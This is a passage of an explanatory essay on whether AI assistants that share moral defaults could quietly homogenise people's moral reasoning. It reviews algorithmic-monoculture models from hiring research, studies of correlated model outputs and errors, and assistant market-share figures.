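# Shared AI model defaults and the risk of a moral monoculture

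## What a hidden moral monoculture would be

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. More than a billion people now use one, and a few companies' assistants account for most of that use. Some researchers and essayists worry that these assistants handle contested moral questions in much the same way, so that people with little else in common come to think alike about those questions. That outcome would be a moral monoculture, and it would be hidden if the people inside it had no easy way to notice it.

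In an invented case, three strangers named Ruth, Daniel and Amal each have a father in his eighties who lives alone, has begun to forget things and has recently fallen. Ruth believes that children owe their parents care because their parents raised them. Daniel thinks adults owe one another only what they have agreed to. Amal tries to work out which arrangement would leave everybody least badly off. All three ask an assistant what to do. Ruth then moves her father into the spare room, Daniel finds a good care home, and Amal pays someone to come in every morning.

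Nothing there looks like conformity, but suppose all three answers weighed the father's safety, his wishes and the strain on the child, and none mentioned whether a child owes a parent anything in return for an upbringing. Ruth started out believing that a child does. She still does what she would have done because of that belief, but if a neighbour asks her why, she now talks about the stairs and what her father would prefer, and no longer mentions owing him anything.

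Evidence is mixed on how realistic a hidden moral monoculture is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the reasons that people and language models gave for their judgments on real-life dilemmas, sorting those reasons into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the human ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), however, reports that models raise most of the considerations a human raises and add more of their own. Across 100 cases and 11 models, it counted 5,748 considerations that only the model raised and 2,542 that only the human raised, though the count relied partly on another language model, GPT-5.4, as judge. Practical wisdom made up much of the models' surplus.

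These results are compatible, since a long list can still rely on the same few values. The 2,542 misses across 1,100 model-case pairings average a little more than two per pairing, so an omission like the one in Ruth's answer could easily occur. Neither figure shows whether different models miss the same things.

### Base models, post-training and defaults

To build an assistant, a developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This is called a base model. Given a letter to an advice column, it may continue the letter or reply to it. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on human or automated ratings so that it responds to requests.

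Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The base models described here are one example. They observed that almost all the leading language systems of the time derived from a handful of foundation models, and warned that every adapted system inherits the flaws of its foundation. Developers did much less post-training in 2021 than they do now. Post-training can suppress a base model's traits or add new ones, so adapted systems probably inherit flaws less automatically than the warning suggests.

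A default is what an assistant says or does when the user has given no instruction about it. For example, if a user asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning diet, the assistant's default determines whether the recipe contains meat. The default framing of a question is the set of considerations, words and options the assistant uses to present it before giving any verdict. In the case above, the default framing was safety, wishes and strain, and all three verdicts were based on it.

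A model can shift a text's framing even when nobody asks for an opinion. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) had a 2021 version of OpenAI's base model GPT-3 summarise laws, political speeches and works of philosophy from several cultures. The model presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, as a case for controlling immigration. It better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO, perhaps because committees had negotiated the wording. Johnson and colleagues link the shifts to training data that was over 93% English and drew heavily on American sources. Their study is exploratory and qualitative, and it covers a single model that no longer exists, but it shows that a base model can shift a text's framing before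 any post-training.

### What counts as a moral monoculture

In a moral monoculture, many people's moral views or framings are correlated because they share a source, whether or not the views are right. The term adapts "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones.

"Correlated" means that people's views are more alike than they would be if each person had formed them from separate sources, though not necessarily identical. The assistants' default is the cause of the similarity if a different default would have shifted a great many people's views in the same direction. The last clause of the definition is needed because a monoculture of true views is still a monoculture, and nobody in it is well placed to notice if one of the views turns out to be false.

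A hidden moral monoculture can look identical to a reasoned consensus from outside. When a Kantian, a Baptist and a utilitarian each conclude from their own premises that slavery is wrong, their agreement counts for something because refuting one of their arguments leaves the other two standing. Three people who read the same answer and agreed with it have only one argument between them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how people reached their conclusions, not just what they concluded.

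When an assistant censors a topic, by contrast, the user sees the refusal and can look elsewhere. Ruth met no refusal. If she had asked what children owe their parents, she would very likely have received a competent page on it, but the answer she already had seemed complete, so she didn't ask. Nor did anybody set out to change her mind. A default about ageing parents could arise without anyone at any company having held an opinion on them, so rules against manipulative intent would not apply.

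Bias is the easiest of these to confuse with monoculture. GPT-3's lean toward American values was a bias in one model. If ten assistants were biased in ten different directions and their users were spread evenly among them, the users as a group might hold views as varied as before. Ten assistants could also share a framing that any fair-minded panel would call balanced, which would be a monoculture without bias. An audit of one assistant, however careful, therefore can't show whether all assistants share its defaults.

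### Verdicts, reasons and questions

People can be alike in the verdicts they reach, the reasons they weigh, and the questions they raise. Ruth, Daniel and Amal reach different verdicts but weigh the same reasons. Sameness in questions is harder to picture because it consists of questions that never come up. Someone who asks how to roast a leg of lamb gets an oven temperature and no discussion of whether to eat lamb. Leaving that question out is also a default, and possibly an important one, because few requests are explicitly about morality.

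In practice, moral verdicts can vary more than the reasoning behind them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) put four sets of moral test questions to 13 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone may download) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The verdicts differed substantially between languages, but the reasoning was considerably more alike and only partly matched the norms of local communities. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would have concluded that there was healthy diversity. The comparison is between languages, though, so it doesn't measure how closely one company's assistant resembles another's.

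There is some reason to expect convergence particularly in reasons. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews the effects of language models on language, perspective and reasoning. It argues that prediction favours central tendencies and marginalises rare expressions, alternative styles of reasoning and culturally specific voices. A yes-or-no verdict has only two options, so it has little rare content to lose, but a list of considerations can include many uncommon ones, and filial debt may well be one of them.

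### Why nobody would notice

Each user sees only their own conversation. Someone would have to compare Ruth's answer with Daniel's to discover that both had the same gap, and neither of them knows that the other exists. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that each exchange may feel special even though the same models produce them all. If those models serve one moral objective, the essay argues, users inherit a commitment to it "without ever making it".

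An omission is also harder to catch than a claim Daniel thinks is false, because nothing in the text prompts him to look for what is missing.

Meanwhile people still disagree, and most of us take that as a sign that they still think independently. A pollster who asked our three people about care homes would get three different answers, and none of them has a grievance. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a parallel in writing, where help from a shared model may make each author easier to understand while reducing the variety of language across the population. Whether moral advice has a similar effect is an open question. If it does, each person gets decent advice, and the loss shows up only across the population, which individual users don't see.

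### The argument in four premises

1. *Assistants share their defaults.* Products from different companies, given the same contested question and no further instruction, produce answers that are alike in verdict, in reasons or in what they leave out. This is false if assistants differ from one another about as much as the friends, priests, books and columnists whom people would otherwise have consulted.

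2. *Users take the defaults over.* Their own judgment or writing moves toward the assistant's default, a movement called uptake. This is false if people mostly use assistants to tidy up views they already hold, or if the influence wears off within days.

3. *Differences among users do not cancel the common influence.* People bring different beliefs to the conversation, word their questions differently and get different replies. The premise is false if all this drives users apart as strongly as the default draws them together. It might, for example, if assistants mainly agree with whatever view each user has expressed, a tendency called sycophancy.

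4. *The resulting correlation makes moral errors harder to correct.* A moral error is a widely held moral view that is mistaken, or that its holders would reject after better reflection. Correction tends to start with somebody who sees the matter differently, and a monoculture would have fewer such people. This is false if correction comes from people and institutions that the assistants hardly influence, or if a developer can repair a bad default for everyone at once. The second possibility is a serious one: as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out, an improvement to a foundation model can spread just as widely as a flaw.

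Premises 1 to 3 together yield a moral monoculture, and premise 4 gives the reason to be concerned about it, so someone could accept the first three without being concerned. The argument as a whole can also be unlikely to hold even if each premise is likely. A reader who gives each premise a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about 24%. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises probably aren't independent and each is a matter of degree.

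The levels of sameness also have to match. If one study shows that different assistants give the same reasons, and another shows that users adopt an assistant's verdicts, the two findings can't be combined to show that users are becoming more alike. An experiment in which people change their vote after a chat provides little evidence about whether Ruth still sees herself as owing her father something.

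### How many users, and how few suppliers

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) shows growth from 100 million in November 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the Gemini app at one billion users, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026), and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, specifies that these are monthly users. The two totals can't simply be added, because many people use both products and nobody has published the overlap.

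Estimates of each supplier's share of use differ sharply. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives shares of web browser visits. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the marketing agency Graphite's estimates, which include mobile apps.

| Assistant | Browser visits, September 2026 | Browser and mobile app visits, July–September 2026 |
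|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
| Grok | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot | 1.5% | not listed |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The second column is probably closer to ordinary use, since Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) reports Graphite's finding that 89% of sessions worldwide take place on mobile devices. It also notes that Graphite sells search-marketing services and that the count omits desktop apps. In both columns, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) account for more than nine in ten visits to the assistants counted. This agreement is weaker evidence because both sets of figures come from the same analytics firm, Similarweb.

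The gap between the columns matters for premise 1. Pick two visits at random. On the browser figures the chance that both went to the same assistant is about 39%, and on the figures with apps it is about 67%. If the higher number is nearer the truth, most pairs of visits already share a supplier, and a good deal of correlation could follow even if ChatGPT and Gemini had nothing in common. If the lower one is, much more depends on how alike the companies' assistants are. (One assistant may run several models, so a shared supplier doesn't guarantee a shared default.)

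Visit counts also miss the products that other firms build on these models. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products, but doesn't separate those that build on the models from those that only buy access for their staff. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) counted 4 million developers who had built something with its tools. Traffic through Google's programming interface, which other software uses to call its models, has reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, according to Rijo. ChatGPT also appears in Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). A person can therefore encounter the same defaults in several products without ever opening a chatbot.

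A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an assistant acts on, and "billions of principals" is for now a projection. The largest published count for a single company is 1.2 billion weekly users. Adding Gemini's users might bring the total above two billion or hardly change it, depending on how much the two groups overlap, and the number of accounts only roughly matches the number of people.

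## What research on algorithmic monoculture shows, and what carries over to moral questions

A farmer who plants one variety of a crop across a region can lose all of it to a single pathogen. Computer security researchers applied the comparison to networks whose machines all run the same software and so share the same weaknesses. Legal scholars later applied it to credit scoring, because lenders with similar methods had failed together in an economic downturn. In these accounts, monoculture makes decisions better in ordinary times but much worse when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in ordinary times, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaced.

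Most of the research since then is about hiring, lending and college admissions, so it matters which findings depend on features specific to the job market.

### Two firms and one good ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm chooses to rank the candidates with either a private evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a public algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same list to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top person on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked person on its own list who is still available.

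An invented example shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the public ranking does so 60% of the time. The errors follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires, assuming it is equally likely to choose first or second.

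| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the public ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its private ranking | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the public ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The public ranking is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1.236 each. Each would have got 1.242 if both had used private rankings.

The loss comes from the second hire. With the public list, the firm that hires first gets 1.47 on average, compared with 1.43 with private rankings. The second firm then has to take the list's second choice, so any mistake in the list affects both hires. With private rankings, the second firm makes a new ranking of the remaining people and gets 1.05 on average, compared with 1.00 with the public list. The second firm's loss from using the public list is slightly bigger than the first firm's gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan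 compare the situation to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee can either appoint the runner-up or meet again the next day and make a new ranking, and under their conditions it should meet again.

Their theorem is that for any level of private accuracy, some more accurate public algorithm produces this trap, provided two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list is still better on average than the person in second place on it. This is what makes a fresh look worth having.
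- The firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with a public algorithm exactly as accurate as a private evaluator. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use a private evaluator. The proof then raises the algorithm's accuracy until that firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, two firms sharing the algorithm get no more in total than a firm with a private evaluator would get from going first once and second once against a rival using the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm with a private evaluator does better going second when its rival also has one, so two firms with their own private evaluators would get more in total than two sharing the algorithm. This remains true after a further small rise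 in accuracy, which makes the algorithm strictly the better choice for each firm.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three candidates, values drawn from a uniform distribution and normally distributed errors, the firms lose about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. The trap can also be limited to a narrow range of accuracies. In the invented example, it occurs only when the public ranking identifies the best candidate between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms are better off sharing. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. A better shared source can therefore leave everyone worse off, but this is far from a general rule.

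### What happens with many firms

The effect can be much larger in a big market. Peng and Garg (2023) modelled many firms and many applicants in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, where a firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. In a monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, while in a polyculture each firm has its own, because the firms rely on different algorithms whose errors are at least partly independent.

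Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above the common cutoff, so only the applicant's highest estimate matters. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but any single evaluation has a 25% chance of placing Bob above her. As the number of firms grows, the chance that Bob's best score beats hers falls toward zero. In the limit, the market hires exactly the best applicants, however noisy each firm's estimates are. Under monoculture, all firms share one score for Alice, so adding firms doesn't correct an error in it.

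This result requires errors with a light tail, meaning that very large errors are rarer than under an exponential distribution. With many draws, everyone's luckiest error is then about the same size, so the remaining differences reflect true value. If very large errors are more common, one overly generous evaluation can outweigh any real difference. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, proved that with long-tailed errors, a large market with independent evaluations chooses people at random. Independence is therefore valuable only if the judges rarely make very large errors.

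Applicants may also have reasons to like monoculture. Anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can take the job they prefer. Strong applicants face a trade-off, since a single unlucky score can shut them out of every firm.

### The same people rejected everywhere

A different complaint concerns the people the algorithms judge. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, consider a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this is foolish but does not wrong the rejected applicants, because nobody has a general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. (Racial discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons.) They judge the case differently when thousands of employers use one algorithm with the same quirk, because an applicant in brown shoelaces then loses access to a large part of the job market for no good reason.

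Breaking up the dominant supplier might not solve the problem, because rival algorithms can pick up the same quirk from the same data. Creel and Hellman's example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs on which many competing teams trained image classifiers. The classifiers relied on backgrounds and textures, and mistook a squirrel leaning on a wet stone for a sea lion with high confidence. Similarly, being able to choose among several companies' assistants doesn't by itself give users independent sources.

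In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure the problem, which they call outcome homogenization. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would overlap for 1% of people. If they actually overlap for 4%, the ratio is 4.

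They first tested the effect of shared training data on three datasets, including German credit records and US census data. In the census experiments, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models trained either on the same records or on different records from the same source. Sharing records usually raised the ratio, but error rates stayed nearly identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by group could miss it.

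The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In the image experiments, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. For text, they used the foundation model RoBERTa. Failures were most homogeneous when they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Altering less than 0.1% of its parameters reduced homogeneity about as much as retraining all of them.

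These were small classification tasks on models far simpler than today's assistants. Still, they suggest that a shared base model is a weak predictor of how similar two products' outputs will be. The changes developers make to the model afterwards can matter a great deal.

### The case for the defence

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less of a problem than these critics think. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm paper, so the 2026 paper is partly a reassessment by one of the people who started the field.

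They reply to the complaint about exclusion that the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also a one-third chance.

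Monoculture does change who misses out. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, sharing a single algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, whereas using a mixture might not. Hedden and Raghavan reply that other assumptions reverse the comparison, and that bias in one algorithm may be easier to find and fix than bias that emerges from many.

They take the argument about lost information more seriously, but give several reasons to discount it. One is that real judges don't make independent errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, and algorithms often train on overlapping data. The polyculture in the models is therefore better than any employers could have.

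Firms can also opt out of a shared ranking. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) let any number of firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the two-firm paper.) They proved that the best possible arrangement yields at most twice the total value of any arrangement in which no firm would gain by switching rankings on its own.

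The proof compares the settled arrangement, in which no firm wants to switch rankings, with the best one. In the settled arrangement, an earlier firm may already have hired the person a given firm would hire in the best one. If the people already hired in this way account for at least half of the best total, the settled arrangement includes them and so has at least half the value. Otherwise, at least half of the best total comes from people who are still available when the firm's turn comes. Each such firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as hiring that person. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least half the best total between them.

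A factor-of-two bound still allows firms to lose half the possible value, though the losses in the worked examples are much smaller. The bound also requires that candidates' values are never negative and that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If rankings can violate the second condition without limit, the loss has no bound, although Kleinberg and colleagues also give a bound that weakens gradually as the violation grows.

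Hedden and Raghavan's last reply is that a monoculture can use an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many. They tested this with 1,000 simulated candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate carried a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

- *Ordinary monoculture:* all firms shared one estimate of each candidate.
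- *Polyculture:* each firm had its own independent estimate.
- *Ensemble monoculture:* all firms shared the average of the estimates the polyculture firms would have had.

In one version, the firms hired one after another. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and candidates could hold out for a firm they preferred. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the ensemble produced the best hires in both versions and for every number of firms tried. Polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture was further behind.

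The ensemble did better because it used all the available information in every decision, while each firm in the polyculture used only its own part. Hedden and Raghavan accept that gathering all that information may be impractical. A developer building an ensemble of hiring managers, for example, would have to keep collecting the managers' judgments. The simulation also made the ordinary shared algorithm no more accurate than a single firm's estimate, so it doesn't represent the common case in which the shared tool is more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be a separate one, that it explores too few unfamiliar options.

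### Moral views are not scarce

Two firms can't employ the same person, but any number of people can hold the same moral view. This difference changes what much of the research implies about moral questions, for both sides of the argument.

The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model would disappear if both firms could hire the same candidate. Each firm would then do best with the more accurate list, and neither would harm the other by using it. Similarly, if an assistant judges a moral question better than its users do, each user who follows it reaches a better judgment, and nobody has to settle for the second-best view. The two-firm theorem is therefore not evidence for the worry about moral monoculture, although it is the best-known result in the field.

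The reply about exclusion doesn't carry over to moral questions either. Firms with a fixed number of jobs to fill have to move down the list, so somebody the algorithm ranked eighth still gets hired. Users don't have to work through a list of considerations, so filial debt can be missing from every answer, as it was for Ruth, Daniel and Amal. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would exclude more actors than separate ones.

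The argument about pooling information carries over to moral questions, at least in outline. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each of 1,001 people thinking independently has a 60% chance of finding it. If they all follow a shared assistant that is right 70% of the time, each person is more likely to be right, but there is a 30% chance that everyone is wrong together. Without the assistant, the majority would almost never be wrong.

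That calculation overstates what there is to lose, for the same reason Hedden and Raghavan give about hiring managers. People who grew up with the same schools, churches and newspapers never formed their moral views independently, and whole societies have agreed on moral views that their descendants find appalling. The loss depends on how much correlation assistants add to what was already there. They could even reduce it, for instance by showing someone a view that nobody in their town holds.

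### No agreed measure of accuracy

In every hiring model described above, each candidate has a true value. Firms can't see it, but they can later find out roughly whether a hire worked out. Ruth has no similar way to find out whether she took her father in for the right reasons, and people who disagree about what children owe their parents will also disagree about what would count as finding out.

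Researchers can measure how correlated models' failures are without having a right answer to compare them with. Bommasani and colleagues' ratio divides how often all the models fail by how often they would all fail if their failures were independent. A researcher can count any outcome as a failure, such as not mentioning what children owe their parents. If three assistants each leave this out half the time, and do so independently, all three will leave it out in one case out of eight. If all three instead leave it out in three cases out of eight, the ratio is 3. Some of that overlap could be appropriate, because what children owe their parents is irrelevant to many questions about parents, so the test would need questions where people do raise it. Even then, a high ratio would show that the assistants tend to omit the same consideration, but not that they are wrong to omit it.

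The lack of a standard for checking moral answers also weakens the factor-of-two guarantee, which depends on sources being right more often than wrong about every comparison. People who worry about moral monoculture are concerned about moral errors shared by a whole culture. In that case, most sources get the same comparison wrong, and nobody can easily tell.

Ensembles are hard to apply to moral questions for a related reason. Averaging many estimates of one number cancels their errors, but a position halfway between Ruth's and Daniel's views of what children owe their parents isn't obviously more accurate than either. Even a base model trained on the writing of millions of people, which might resemble an ensemble of moral views, loses the uncommon views if its answers reflect the most common ones.

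In Peng and Garg's polyculture, by contrast, one firm's high opinion is enough to get a candidate hired. A moral consideration can survive in a similar way if one priest, aunt or novelist keeps insisting on it. Hedden and Raghavan note that an ensemble could copy this rule too, by giving each candidate the highest score from any of its component algorithms. The moral equivalent would be an assistant that mentions every consideration that is important in any serious outlook. This would preserve more variety, but the answers would be long and include some bad considerations, much as long-tailed errors let poor candidates through.

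### Readers interpret advice

In most of these models, a firm hires the top available person on its list. Kleinberg and colleagues call this rule "obedience-constrained", though they also study firms that may choose someone else. But a person who reads moral advice can dispute it, accept only part of it or forget it. Since people bring different beliefs to the same text, their conclusions will be less alike than the answers they read. The hiring models therefore probably overstate how much correlation a shared moral adviser would produce, and only studies of actual users can show by how much.

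Interpreting an answer for themselves protects people less well when the answer leaves out a reason. People who already hold a strong view may easily supply the missing reason, but those who ask because they have no idea what to think probably won't.

### Little reward for being different

Competition can counteract monoculture when people gain by differing from one another. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, illustrates this with the word game Scattergories. Players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Players who share a source of ideas therefore have a reason to avoid its most obvious suggestion. Raghavan's model predicts that competition will reduce homogenization in markets that reward novelty, and the results matched this prediction when language models played a similar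 game.

The guarantee from Kleinberg and colleagues also depends on private gain. When every firm uses the same ranking, a firm that finds a different source can hire good people whom the others overlooked, and this limits how bad the overall outcome can get. Ruth gains nothing comparable by finding a reason that Daniel and Amal have missed. Looking for it takes effort, and most of the benefit of having another view goes to other people. Often she has an incentive to agree instead, since it is easier to live among people who agree with you.

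Some people, such as columnists, preachers, philosophers and candidates for office, do gain from saying something different about morality. Companies might also compete by offering assistants with distinct moral outlooks, if enough customers wanted them. Competition could therefore keep some variety in public argument, but it gives the three people with ageing fathers little reason to look beyond the first good answer.

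## How assistants from different companies come to give similar answers

If Daniel did look beyond the first good answer, he would probably try another company's assistant. That would give him an independent view only if different influences had shaped the second assistant. Assistants from different companies may give similar answers because their training text overlaps, they are trained on other models' outputs, their raters have similar tastes, or their written rules are similar. Researchers have measured the similarity better than any of its causes, but they have mostly studied metaphors, quiz answers and forecasts rather than moral advice.

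### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning and wording close together. Plotted in two dimensions, the 1,250 responses formed two visible clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

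They then repeated the exercise with 100 open-ended questions taken from real chatbot conversations. On their similarity scale, identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A single model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching models added little variety. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

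Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results using some of the original data. In 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%, so one image dominated and many others appeared rarely. They also collected new metaphors from 15 more recent models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the river appeared in 81% of those about time. But time is an unusually uniform topic. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up about 48% of the responses they could classify.

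A more serious objection is that two answers to the same question share a subject, length and tone, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than a comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

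Neither team compared the models with people, who have also long described time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human responses, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Premise 1 depends on this comparison, since it says that assistants are more alike than the people and books that users would otherwise consult. Research on creative tasks provides some evidence for the premise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

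### The same wrong answers

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models making random errors would choose the same one a third of the time. The pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

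Models can easily match more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. In the collection of 71, the match rate was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accurate models from different companies therefore made many of the same mistakes, and companies are most likely to build assistants on these models. Some of the matches may come from errors in the answer key, which would make two correct models appear to share a mistake.

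Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But this correlation can be high without any shared influence. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would make both wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The 0.77 may therefore partly reflect all three models giving probabilities close to 50%.

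### Overlapping training text

Much of the text used to train base models comes from the public web. If two companies train on many of the same pages, their models can pick up the same habits before either company begins post-training.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for shared habits in base models from three developers: Meta's Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A base model only continues text, so they gave each one an opening that an assistant might write, beginning "Sure! Happy to help", and had it complete a metaphor 100 times per topic. The table shows the most common image for each topic and its share of the responses.

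| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three base models had the same top answer for doubt and for language, and similar top answers for hope. Their top answers for time and nostalgia differed.

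This is suggestive, but Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the training text, and their preliminary analysis found that how often an image occurs in such text doesn't by itself predict which one a model will favour. Models might give similar answers even if companies trained them on entirely different web pages, because the people who wrote those pages grew up with the same clichés. Spiro found a hint of this in forecasting. Across five subject areas, the models' biases closely matched those of human forecasters on questions settled before ChatGPT existed, although five areas are too few to support a strong conclusion.

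If assistants give similar answers because their training texts overlap, a company could find different text. If the similarity comes from what people generally write, another sample of that writing won't help much, and the company would need text from people who think differently.

### Training on other models' outputs

Paying people to write sample answers for training a new model is expensive, so developers often have an existing model write them. Fortier and colleagues warn that if the older model's answers lack variety, the new model's answers will too, and can vary even less. Text from chatbots also ends up on the web, and developers train later base models on it.

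An earlier study gives some idea of how large the effect could be. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for model output that varies less than the human-written data behind it. The researchers took 742 books, each with ten Goodreads reviews, and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked every review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books with an average score above 0.95, which means that all the reviews were positive, since each average covers at most ten.

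| Who or what wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, a base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 after training on sample conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant version | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

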